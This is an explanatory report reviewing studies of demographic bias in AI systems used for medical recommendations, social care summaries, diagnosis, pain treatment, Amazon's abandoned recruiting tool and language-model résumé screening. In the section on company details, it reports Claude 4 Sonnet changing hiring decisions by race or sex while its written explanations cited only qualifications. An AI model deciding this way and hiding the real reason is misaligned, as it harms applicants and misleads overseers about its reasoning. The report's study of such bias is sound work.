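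The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often recommended no further testing for those described as having a low income. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of a patient's demographic group, without a medical need. Omar and colleagues report that the main differences remained after they corrected for multiple statistical tests.

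After the correction, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be small. With 1.7 million outputs, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, and Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional. The income result is the easiest to judge, because a patient's income has no bearing on whether a scan is medically necessary.

### Summaries of social care records

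Language models also summarize records for the people who decide what care someone gets. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested such summaries for bias using social workers' real notes on the needs of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman used a language model to write a second version of each note with the sex changed, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length. He left out notes that would not make sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

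Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART were from 2019. Rickman counted words related to health and appearance in the summaries. The table gives the totals for Gemma and Llama 3.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
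| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. T5 and BART fell in between. BART, for example, used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men.

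Gemma's summaries were also vaguer about women. In one pair, the man was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent "despite her limitations". Rickman found only 18 medical terms across all four models' summaries that were missing from the original notes, so Gemma mostly omitted women's problems rather than inventing men's.

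This is good evidence that Gemma treated the two sexes differently. Rickman corrected for testing thousands of words, and the pattern appeared again in about 400 invented case notes. The claim that women would get less care as a result is a prediction, because no social worker used the summaries to make a decision.

### Fourteen significant results out of 288

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) examined whether models diagnose some groups less accurately. They wrote eight versions of each of 286 cases from a quiz in the journal *Radiology*, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Three radiologists compared the models' answers with the published diagnoses.

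The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each received the patient's history with either the images or a written description of them. The researchers tried three prompts: a basic prompt, a "self-consistency" prompt that told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and a "chain of thought" prompt that told it to think step by step. They ran everything three times, which produced 123,552 responses.

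The researchers found ten significant differences by race and four by sex, and concluded that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases in diagnostic radiology". However, they ran so many tests that chance could explain all 14. Three models, two kinds of input and three prompts make 18 settings. In each setting, they compared six pairs of racial groups separately for men and women, for a total of 18 × 6 × 2 = 216 comparisons. They also compared women with men in each of the four racial groups, for another 18 × 4 = 72. The table compares the number of significant differences with the one in twenty expected by chance.

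| | Comparisons | Significant results expected by chance | Significant results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 216 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Sex | 72 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Total | 288 | 14.4 | 14 |

The smallest p-value in the study was 0.02, although chance alone should produce about three below 0.01 in 288 tests. No result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.00017.

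Horiuchi and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests because the study was exploratory and they feared that a strict correction would hide real differences. Skipping the correction is reasonable when choosing what to study next, but the uncorrected results do not support the conclusion that the models are biased. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the bias and that it may be premature to call the differences definitive evidence.

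The comparisons also overlap, so one unusual figure can produce several significant results. For example, Gemini's accuracy on images with the basic prompt was 28.9% for Hispanic women, significantly higher than for white women, Black women and Hispanic men. All 14 significant results come from six of the 18 settings. The overlap does not change the number of significant results expected by chance, but it makes the actual number more variable, so even a count well above 14 would be weaker evidence than it seems.

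The researchers point out that accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten significant race comparisons, more than for any other group. Two of those four comparisons use the same result, GPT-5's 48.4% accuracy for Black women when it was given the images and the basic prompt. Its accuracy was 51.0% for both white and Hispanic women, a gap of 2.6 points, or 23 of 858 answers.

When GPT-5 saw the images, it was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients of the same sex with all three prompts, by 1.6 points on average. This could be a small real gap, but every comparison used the same 286 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate for Black patients in four of the six equivalent comparisons. Checking whether the gap is real would require testing GPT-5 on new cases.

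The study makes large gaps in accuracy unlikely but cannot rule out small ones. For the comparison between Black and white women, the confidence interval runs from almost no difference to accuracy about 5 points lower for Black women.

Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that the chain-of-thought prompt may reduce bias, because it produced no significant differences, while the basic prompt produced ten and self-consistency four. Each prompt had 96 comparisons, so about five significant results would be expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of finding none would be only 0.7%. But the significant results came from only six of the 18 settings. If those six were picked at random, at least one of the three prompts would have none about 15% of the time, so the evidence that chain of thought reduces bias is weak.

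None of this contradicts the findings of Omar and colleagues, because a model could diagnose two patients equally well and still recommend an expensive scan for only one of them. Their study supports the claim that a patient's background can change the care a model recommends. The radiology study does not establish that race or sex changes how often a diagnosis is correct.

### Diagnoses in ambiguous cases

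Race and sex may matter more when the symptoms fit several diagnoses. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026), McCalla, Li and colleagues wrote 1,152 short case descriptions and gave them to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Half described clear anorexia, and the other half described signs such as weight loss and social withdrawal that could also point to depression.

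The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, whatever the patient's background. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 25% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 30% of men and 18% of women. These gaps are too large to be chance results from running many tests, and all ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white ones.

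In 720 responses about white women, the models never diagnosed depression, but they did in about half of the responses about white men. It would be surprising if the word "woman" had such a strong effect on all ten models, especially as doctors tend to diagnose depression more often in women. An accidental difference between the case descriptions could produce the same pattern. McCalla and colleagues say the clinical text was identical within each pair, so this is only a suspicion, but someone should check the published descriptions before relying on the size of the gaps.

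The study can show whether diagnoses were consistent across versions of the same patient, but it also cannot show which patients got a worse diagnosis, because the ambiguous cases have no correct answer.

### Pain treatment in newer models

US doctors have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so a model that learned from their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews cite earlier research in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment by race and sex. In November 2026, they tested 17 newer models, some with several settings, on 50 cases written by a clinician and six of their own. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, which Reflection AI had released the month before. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name, as in swap tests with résumés.

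Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 69 or so normally expected by chance. None remained significant after correction across the whole study. The number was probably low because nearly half the comparisons used only the six cases, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

Young and Matthews also calculated how large a gap their data could rule out. On the clinician's cases, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points out of 10, and the data ruled out gaps much above a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. Most comparisons ruled out gaps of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid, but a few did not. When the researchers corrected only within each model, six differences remained. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the white man's or offered the Black patient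 an opioid more often.

Two of the researchers' observations show how easily a swap test can mislead. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses, so the test could hardly find bias in how they judged pain. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but most of that gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name for white men, they might have reported a racial difference.

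The clearest finding by Omar and colleagues was about income, which Young and Matthews did not vary, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict. Young and Matthews also used short cases and limited the models to brief answers, so bias could still appear in longer notes or open-ended advice.

The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's race or sex. For the same white man, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Two copies of Gemma 3 running on different systems differed by about 25 percentage points, so a hospital cannot rely on a test of the same model on someone else's system.

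## Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known case of AI bias in hiring is a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that Amazon discovered the tool marked women down and abandoned it. The report, dated 10 October 2018, is based on accounts from five unnamed people familiar with the project. Nobody has published the code, the résumés or any figure for how much lower women scored, so outsiders cannot calculate error rates as they could for the medical models.

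### What Reuters reported

Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh that began work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that would search the web for people worth recruiting and rate each candidate from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of Dastin's sources said the ideal was an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned to recognize about 50,000 terms that appeared on past candidates' résumés. The team trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of which came from men.

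By 2015, Amazon had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models lowered the score of résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also lowered the scores of graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score, according to one of Dastin's sources. Skills that most IT applicants list, such as writing code in various languages, had little effect.

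Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it knew about, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. By early 2017, executives had lost hope for the project and Amazon had disbanded the team.

### Common errors in retellings

Bias was not the only reason the project ended. According to Dastin's sources, problems with the data led the models to often recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) mentions the lack of useful candidates, but Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives only the risk of further discrimination as the reason. *Automated Hiring at Amazon*, a business-school case by Wicks, Budd and colleagues (2021), describes the tool's recruits as excellent performers. The case is openly fictionalized,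 but anyone who takes it as history will think Amazon gave up a tool that worked.

A model whose recommendations are nearly random, and therefore useless for finding good engineers, can still consistently subtract points from résumés that contain the word "women's".

Retellings also tend to imply that Amazon used the tool to hire people. Privacy International writes that the company "abandoned its use", and Goodman's (2018) article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, says that Amazon "stopped using" it. But Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Both accounts could be true if recruiters saw the ratings but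 made their own assessments. An earlier version of the story, carried by Arab News in 2018, does not include Amazon's denial.

Dastin did not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool. Recruiters saw its recommendations, so it may have caused allocative harm, but nobody has documented any.

Goodman also writes that Amazon cancelled the project after a year. But according to Reuters, the company took about a year to notice the bias, and the team continued until late 2016 or early 2017.

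### Why a male majority does not explain the penalty

Dastin attributes the bias to training résumés that came mostly from men. This cannot be the full explanation, because a model can learn from a mostly male group without penalizing women. The result depends on what the models were trained to predict, which Dastin does not report.

Suppose the tool was a logistic regression with one weight for each term:

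$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a "yes", *b* is a constant, and each *x* is 1 if the résumé contains that term and 0 otherwise. The left side is the log-odds. A term with a negative weight *w* lowers the score.

Suppose also that 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied and the company hired 800 of the men, or 10%. The word "women's" appears on 200 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. The label is whether the company hired the applicant.

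If the company also hired 10% of the women, it hired about 20 of the 200 who used the word. Their odds of getting the job were 20 to 180, the same as the men's odds of 800 to 7,200, so the word's weight is ln(1), which is zero. The weight would still be zero if men had sent 99% of these résumés instead of 80%.

**Unequal hiring rates.** If the company hired only 5% of the women, it hired about 10 of those 200. Relative to men, the word's weight is

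$$w = \ln\frac{10/190}{800/7200} = \ln\frac{9}{19} \approx -0.75$$

The penalty would lower an applicant's chance from 50% to 32%. This assumes that nothing else on the résumés explains the lower hiring rate. If the women had less experience, for example, and the model had that information, it would assign some or all of the penalty to experience instead.

**Resemblance to current staff.** A model can also ignore hiring decisions and learn which terms distinguish the company's engineers from a general pool of people. Suppose that 20% of the engineers and 50% of the general pool are women, and that one woman in ten uses the word in both. It then appears on 2% of the engineers' résumés and 5% of the others, so its weight is

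$$w = \ln\frac{0.02}{0.05} \approx -0.92$$

This weight is relative to a word that is equally common in both pools. A word that only men use would get ln(0.8/0.5), or about +0.47. Here the shortage of women is enough to cause the penalty, even if the company never treated a female applicant unfairly. But the penalty depends on the general pool, and would disappear if women made up 20% of that pool too.

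Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, say that Amazon's model learned from past hiring data that men were more likely to get the job. Goodman says that the software learned from the résumés of existing engineers, who were mostly men. Either explanation could account for the reported penalty, if it was real, but equal hiring rates could not. Both sources cite the Reuters report and offer no further evidence.

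The report mentions patterns in résumés but not hiring decisions, which slightly favours the resemblance explanation. The plan to search the web also slightly favours it, because software for that purpose has to pick likely recruits out of a much larger population. But Dastin describes the training data as résumés that people submitted, which would include those of applicants Amazon rejected. The low weight on common skills fits both explanations, since a skill that nearly everyone lists cannot separate one group from another.

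Chance may also have played a part. A model for one job in one city might have been trained on only 20 résumés containing the word "women's". Even if the company hired 10% of such applicants on average, there would be a 12% chance that it hired none of these 20, and the model could learn a heavy penalty. Among 500 models, this would happen many times. But chance would also raise the word's weight in other models, and Dastin does not say how many of the 500 had the penalty.

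The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A model trained on unequal hiring decisions needs a better label, as did the health-risk score that used medical cost as a measure of illness. Adding more women's résumés would not help, because the weight stays at −0.75 as long as the hiring rates are 10% and 5%. In a model that scores résumés by their resemblance to engineers' résumés, the weight would fall to zero if half of the engineers' résumés came from women.

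### Why deleting words leaves the bias in place

Suppose that the word "women's" and the name of a women's college always appear on the same résumés, and that together they lower the score by 0.75. The model might split the penalty evenly, at about −0.37 each. Setting the weight for "women's" to zero would then leave half of the penalty. If a developer instead deleted the word and retrained the model, the college name would carry the full −0.75. On real résumés, such terms appear together only some of the time, so deleting one usually removes some of the penalty.

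Weaker proxies are harder to spot. If 30% of the men and 15% of the women in the invented company's data wrote "executed", and the hiring rates were again 10% and 5%, the company hired 9.4% of those who used the verb and 8.8% of those who did not. On its own, the verb would get a weight of only about +0.07, which a person checking the list of weights would probably overlook. But a model with 50,000 terms can contain many such words, and their effects add up.

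Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much of this information real résumés contain. They used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, who had also reported their gender. To keep a model from learning only that men and women apply for different jobs, they paired each man's résumé with a woman's that listed similar skills, the same level and field of education, and experience within two years of his. This produced 174,000 pairs. They then removed more and more information from the résumés and tested how well a model could still predict the applicant's gender.

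| Information removed | Model | AUC for predicting sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | Word weights | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word weights | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word weights | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word weights | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
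| Also the 40,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird is a neural network for long documents that uses context as well as individual words. Its higher score suggests that the way people write also reveals their sex. The researchers had to remove 40,000 terms to bring its score close to that of random guessing. Amazon's models recognized only about 50,000 terms.

Even these figures may understate the problem, because Parasurama and Sedoc removed the terms from the test résumés without retraining BigBird. A model trained on the shortened résumés could learn to use the remaining clues, so its AUC might be well above 0.54.

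The terms that best predicted a woman included "ballet", "wellesley" (presumably from Wellesley College, a women's college in Massachusetts), and "grace" and "hopper" (probably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing). Terms that predicted a man included "eagle", "scout" and "forklift". The 20 verbs most predictive of men included "inspected" and "founded" but not "executed" or "captured". This does not contradict Dastin's source, because Amazon's applicants may have written differently, but it is a reason not to treat "executed" and "captured" as typically male in general.

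Removing terms can also reduce a hiring model's performance. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants got a callback, and its performance began to fall only once they had removed enough terms to reduce the AUC for predicting sex to about 0.7. However, they measured performance by how well the model matched past callbacks. If recruiters had favoured men, part of the decline would be the model's reduced ability to copy that preference.

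As with the chest X-ray models, information about sex does harm only if the model uses it. In the example with equal hiring rates, using the applicant's sex would not improve the model's predictions, even if every résumé stated it. Proxies do harm when the label or the comparison pool makes them useful for prediction.

*Bias in Bios* (2019) tested the effect of removing explicit signs of gender in a related task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Removing them narrowed the gaps between women and men in how often the classifiers recognized the right occupation, and hardly changed overall accuracy. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and they still tended to favour whichever sex was already more common there.

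### Hobbies, colleges and AI-written résumés

More capable models can draw conclusions from details that a simple word list would miss. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 large language models résumés without names, to which they had added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant's sex and ethnicity. The models identified sex with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1, mostly from hobbies and activities.

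These scores probably exaggerate how much real hobbies reveal. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical hobbies, such as building computers for men and baking pastries for women. In the real résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, removing hobbies left the AUC at 0.75.

A college can signal an applicant's race as well as sex. In an experiment on hiring by language models, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) used alumni groups at Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, to suggest that applicants were Black, and groups at Georgetown and Emory to suggest that they were white. A college also signals prestige and region, so a lower score for its graduates does not prove that a model reacted to race. Prestige or region could also explain why Amazon's tool downgraded graduates of two women's colleges,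 but sex is the more likely reason because the tool also penalized the word "women's."

Applicants may not have written the words in their résumés that reveal their sex. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, asked several language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles. They paired each profile with the same 40 names, half male and half female, which gave 1,200 résumés per model.

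They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*, for example. They trained a logistic regression on the remaining words, using a standard formula that gives rarer words more influence:

$$\text{value of a word} = \text{times it appears} \times \left(\ln\frac{\text{all résumés}}{\text{résumés with the word}} + 1\right)$$

A formula can weight words by rarity, so that each use of a word found on only 12 of 1,200 résumés counts 5.6 times as much as each use of a word found on all of them. If Amazon's models used a similar formula, that would help explain why common programming skills mattered so little.

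The classifier reliably distinguished résumés with male names from those with female names. It relied on subtle differences in how often the language models used one neutral German word instead of a synonym. Signs of Turkish or German ethnicity were much weaker. A list of sensitive words would not help, because no single word on these résumés refers to sex.

### Amazon's later hiring software

In 2018, one of Dastin's sources said Amazon still used a "much-watered down version" of the tool for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again to automate hiring, this time with a focus on diversity.

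In 2022, the news site Recode drew on a confidential Amazon document to describe a newer system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, an article on the recruiting site ERE, quotes Recode's report. It says the system predicted which applicants would succeed in certain corporate and warehouse jobs and sent them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. Recruiting News Network's *Are laid off Amazon recruiters being replaced by robots?* (2022) adds that, according to the document, the system was guarded against bias by race and sex.

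The system reportedly looked for applicants whose résumés resembled those of high-performing employees. This design produced the weight of −0.92 in the calculation above, although Amazon could have avoided the penalty by balancing the data or correcting the scores.

The internal document, from 2021, said that the model's precision was comparable to that of the manual process and that the model was "not evidencing adverse impact". Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. Comparable precision is weak evidence of fairness, because precision covers only the selected applicants and ignores suitable women whom the system passed over. Matching the manual process is also a poor standard if past recruiters were biased. The claim about adverse impact is more relevant, but the press accounts give no selection rates to support it.

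In an undated statement, Amazon said it uses machine learning for some types of role to move applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else. This limits the harm from a biased score, because an applicant the software overlooks can still get an interview, but more slowly. The company also said it monitors outcomes by gender and race and that the tool works fairly, but it gave no figures.

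A later Amazon account, looking ahead to 2026, describes software used in initial screening to assess how well candidates fit a role. Among candidates who reached an interview, those assessed with the software were 24% more likely to get a positive result than those assessed without it. This suggests that the software picks stronger candidates, but the comparison excludes candidates who didn't reach an interview and doesn't separate results by sex.

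Amazon now sells hiring software to other employers. On 28 April 2026, its cloud computing business, AWS, released a preview of Connect Talent, which interviews candidates by voice and scores their answers (AWS, *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)*, 2026). Recruiters see scores and transcripts but not names or résumés, according to Quartz (2026), and they make the final decision. Amazon says this design promotes objectivity by focusing on skills instead of demographics.

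Scoring software can still detect a candidate's sex when names are hidden from recruiters. A voice often reveals it, and mentioning in an interview that one captained a women's chess club gives the same clue as listing it on a résumé. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*, Amazon's decades of hiring data informed the assessments, which are meant to predict "candidate success". AWS does not explain there how it measured success, and Dastin's report likewise left open what the original tool's models had to predict.

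## Language models that rank job applicants

Amazon trained its recruiting tool on the résumés of its own past applicants. Employers can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model trained on a wide range of text. Outside researchers can run these models too and measure gaps between groups, which they could not do with Amazon's tool. One early audit, from 2024, mostly found a preference for white and male names. In another from the same year, the favoured group varied by job. Most later audits have found a preference for women, and often for Black applicants.

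### Two ways to rank résumés

One method ranks résumés by their similarity to the job advert. It uses an embedding model to convert the advert and each résumé into long lists of numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, so the résumés whose lists are most similar to the advert's rank highest.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models this way. They combined each advert with ten differently worded instructions and averaged the results:

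$$\text{sim}(r, d) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} v_r \cdot v_{d,t}$$

Here $v_r$ is the list for résumé *r*, and $v_{d,t}$ is the list for advert *d* with instruction *t*. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an advert becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a résumé becomes (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The résumé includes the applicant's name, so changing the name changes the résumé's numbers slightly, perhaps to (0.62, 0.785). The similarity rises to 0.967, although the qualifications are the same.

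The other method is to instruct a chatbot in words to score a résumé, accept or reject it, choose between two applicants or rank a whole list.

With either method, a small difference in scores matters more when few applicants succeed. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that a model marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the other group passes, the marked-down group's pass rate is 8% lower in relative terms. If a tenth of the other group passes, it is 16% lower, and if one in a hundred passes, it is 24% lower.

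### What a name conveys

Most of these audits are swap tests that put different names on the same résumé. Researchers choose names that Americans strongly associate with one sex and one racial group, but names also carry other information. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, used Gary and Todd as names for white men. Both were most popular for boys born in the mid-20th century, so they may suggest an older applicant. Mohammad, one of their names for Black men, also suggests a religion. Names can signal social class too, because parents with different incomes and education tend to choose different ones.

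Researchers can reduce these problems but not remove them. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) matched male and female names on popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues added membership of groups such as a Black student union, because names alone are ambiguous. Using many names also helps, because one unusual name can create a false gap, as "Greg Baker" nearly did in the test of pain treatment.

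### The first audits

In March 2024, the Bloomberg reporters Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published a test of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They used eight résumés, according to ZDNET. Each name they used belongs to people of one racial or ethnic group at least 90% of the time, according to beSpacific. GPT-3.5 ranked the résumés 1,000 times. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes the reporters' conclusion that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to "fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination".

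Wilson and Caliskan report that Black women came top in only 11% of tests for software engineering jobs, a widely repeated result that is weaker than it sounds. If the eight résumés in each test covered four racial groups and two sexes, an even share would be 12.5%, and chance alone could produce a shortfall that small in 1,000 rankings (p of about 0.15). But the four-fifths rule, a common US benchmark, compares each group with the most successful one, so a group at 11% would fail if any other group came top more than 13.75% of the time. Which groups did better also varied by job. Hispanic women came top for human resources jobs twice as often as men, and retail was the only job in which no group was at a disadvantage.

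Wilson and Caliskan used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added 80 names to the résumés, 20 each associated with Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and selected the top 10% of résumés for each job description. They tested three models on each occupation, for a total of 27 tests per comparison.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
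|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants, so they show how consistently the models preferred a group but not by how much. If each test pooled all the adverts for an occupation, the test for accountants covered about 105,000 selections, and a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would have been statistically significant. Those selections came from only 133 résumés, reused under different names, so they are not independent evidence.

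The choice of names reversed the result for race. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

The models may therefore have reacted partly to how rare a name was. Real Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage, because their names do tend to be rarer, but a white applicant with a rare name might be too. Matching names by frequency is also imprecise, because the counts include every use of a word, and the lists included Hope, May, Virginia and Kenya, which are also ordinary words or place names.

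### Audits that found women favoured

An, Huang and colleagues also randomly assigned names to résumés in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). In a 2024 preprint of the same title, they had OpenAI's GPT score each résumé from 0 to 100. The published study covered five models, which favoured women and disadvantaged Black men, according to the researchers' own summary, *AI in hiring*, on VoxDev. Karvonen and Marks describe the effects as mild, at 1% to 2%, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

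*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested how 22 models chose between a male and a female applicant for jobs in 70 occupations. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases and the man in 43.1%. All 22 models significantly favoured women.

A model that judged only the CVs would choose the same one both times, so the woman would win once and lose once. A model that always chose the first CV would produce the same result. A gap of 13.8 points therefore means that in at least 13.8% of pairs, the woman won both times, whichever CV had her name on it.

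The preference for women almost disappeared when the models rated one CV at a time from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was slightly higher, but the difference was negligible and not statistically significant for any single model. A rough calculation suggests that women would have been chosen at most about 54% of the time if the models had always picked the CV they rated higher. Direct comparison therefore seems to increase the preference, though the rating scale may also be too coarse to show all of it.

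The order of the CVs mattered more than the applicant's sex. The models chose the first applicant in 63.5% of cases, 27 points more than the second. Swapping the names cancelled this effect in the comparison of women and men, but the effect remains when an employer runs each comparison only once.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 older and newer models. It tested them on about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of invented applicants for each advert. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, and the model had to accept or reject each one for a phone interview.

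GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white ones, and women 1.9 points less often than men. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite an experiment at 108 large US companies in which employers called back applicants with Black names 1.6 points less often.

None of the later models significantly favoured white or male names. After correction for multiple tests, seven of the 13 favoured Black applicants, with white applicants' acceptance rates up to 3.0 percentage points lower. Nine of the 12 later models tested for sex differences favoured women, with men's rates up to 5.8 percentage points lower. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

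Most decisions did not depend on the name. GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the pairs that compared race. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times.

### Company details and edited models

A model can pass a simple test and still treat groups differently in a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks gave models a basic hiring task with instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no gap in acceptance rates between groups. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted white applicants 6 to 9 percentage points less often than Black applicants with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models also accepted men less often than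 women, usually by a smaller margin.

The gap disappeared when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to reason in writing before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's statements about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks suspected were the cause, made little difference.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or sex changed. This bias was not visible in its written explanations, where neither race nor sex appeared as a reason and there were only ordinary comments about qualifications.

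Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the numbers that four open models use internally while they read a résumé. For race, the edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented cases that differ in the person's race, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the two groups differ.
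3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its internal numbers, *v*, to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

For example, if Black applicants average 3 along this direction and white applicants average −1, the midpoint is 1. The edit sets every applicant's value to 1 and leaves the rest of the information unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex.

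The edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on résumés that signalled race only through a college alumni group, although the direction came from different texts with explicit signals. This suggests the models were reacting to race and not just to a college's prestige or region.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. MMLU does not measure how well a model judges applicants, so the effect on the quality of hiring decisions is unknown. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which employers do not have when they use a closed model such as GPT-4o.

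### Why the direction changes

The main audits differ in several ways at once. In the table, gaps are in percentage points unless the cell says otherwise.

| Audit | Task | Result by sex | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank by similarity | Men favoured in most tests that found a gap | White names favoured, or Black names if equally common |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Accept or reject | Women 1.9 lower | Black applicants 2.1 lower |
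| Gao and colleagues, later models | Accept or reject | Men up to 5.8 lower | White applicants up to 3.0 lower |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Men scored lower | Black men at a disadvantage |
| Rozado | Choose one of two | Men 13.8 lower | Not tested |
| Karvonen and Marks | Accept or reject, with Meta's details | Men lower | White applicants up to 11 lower |

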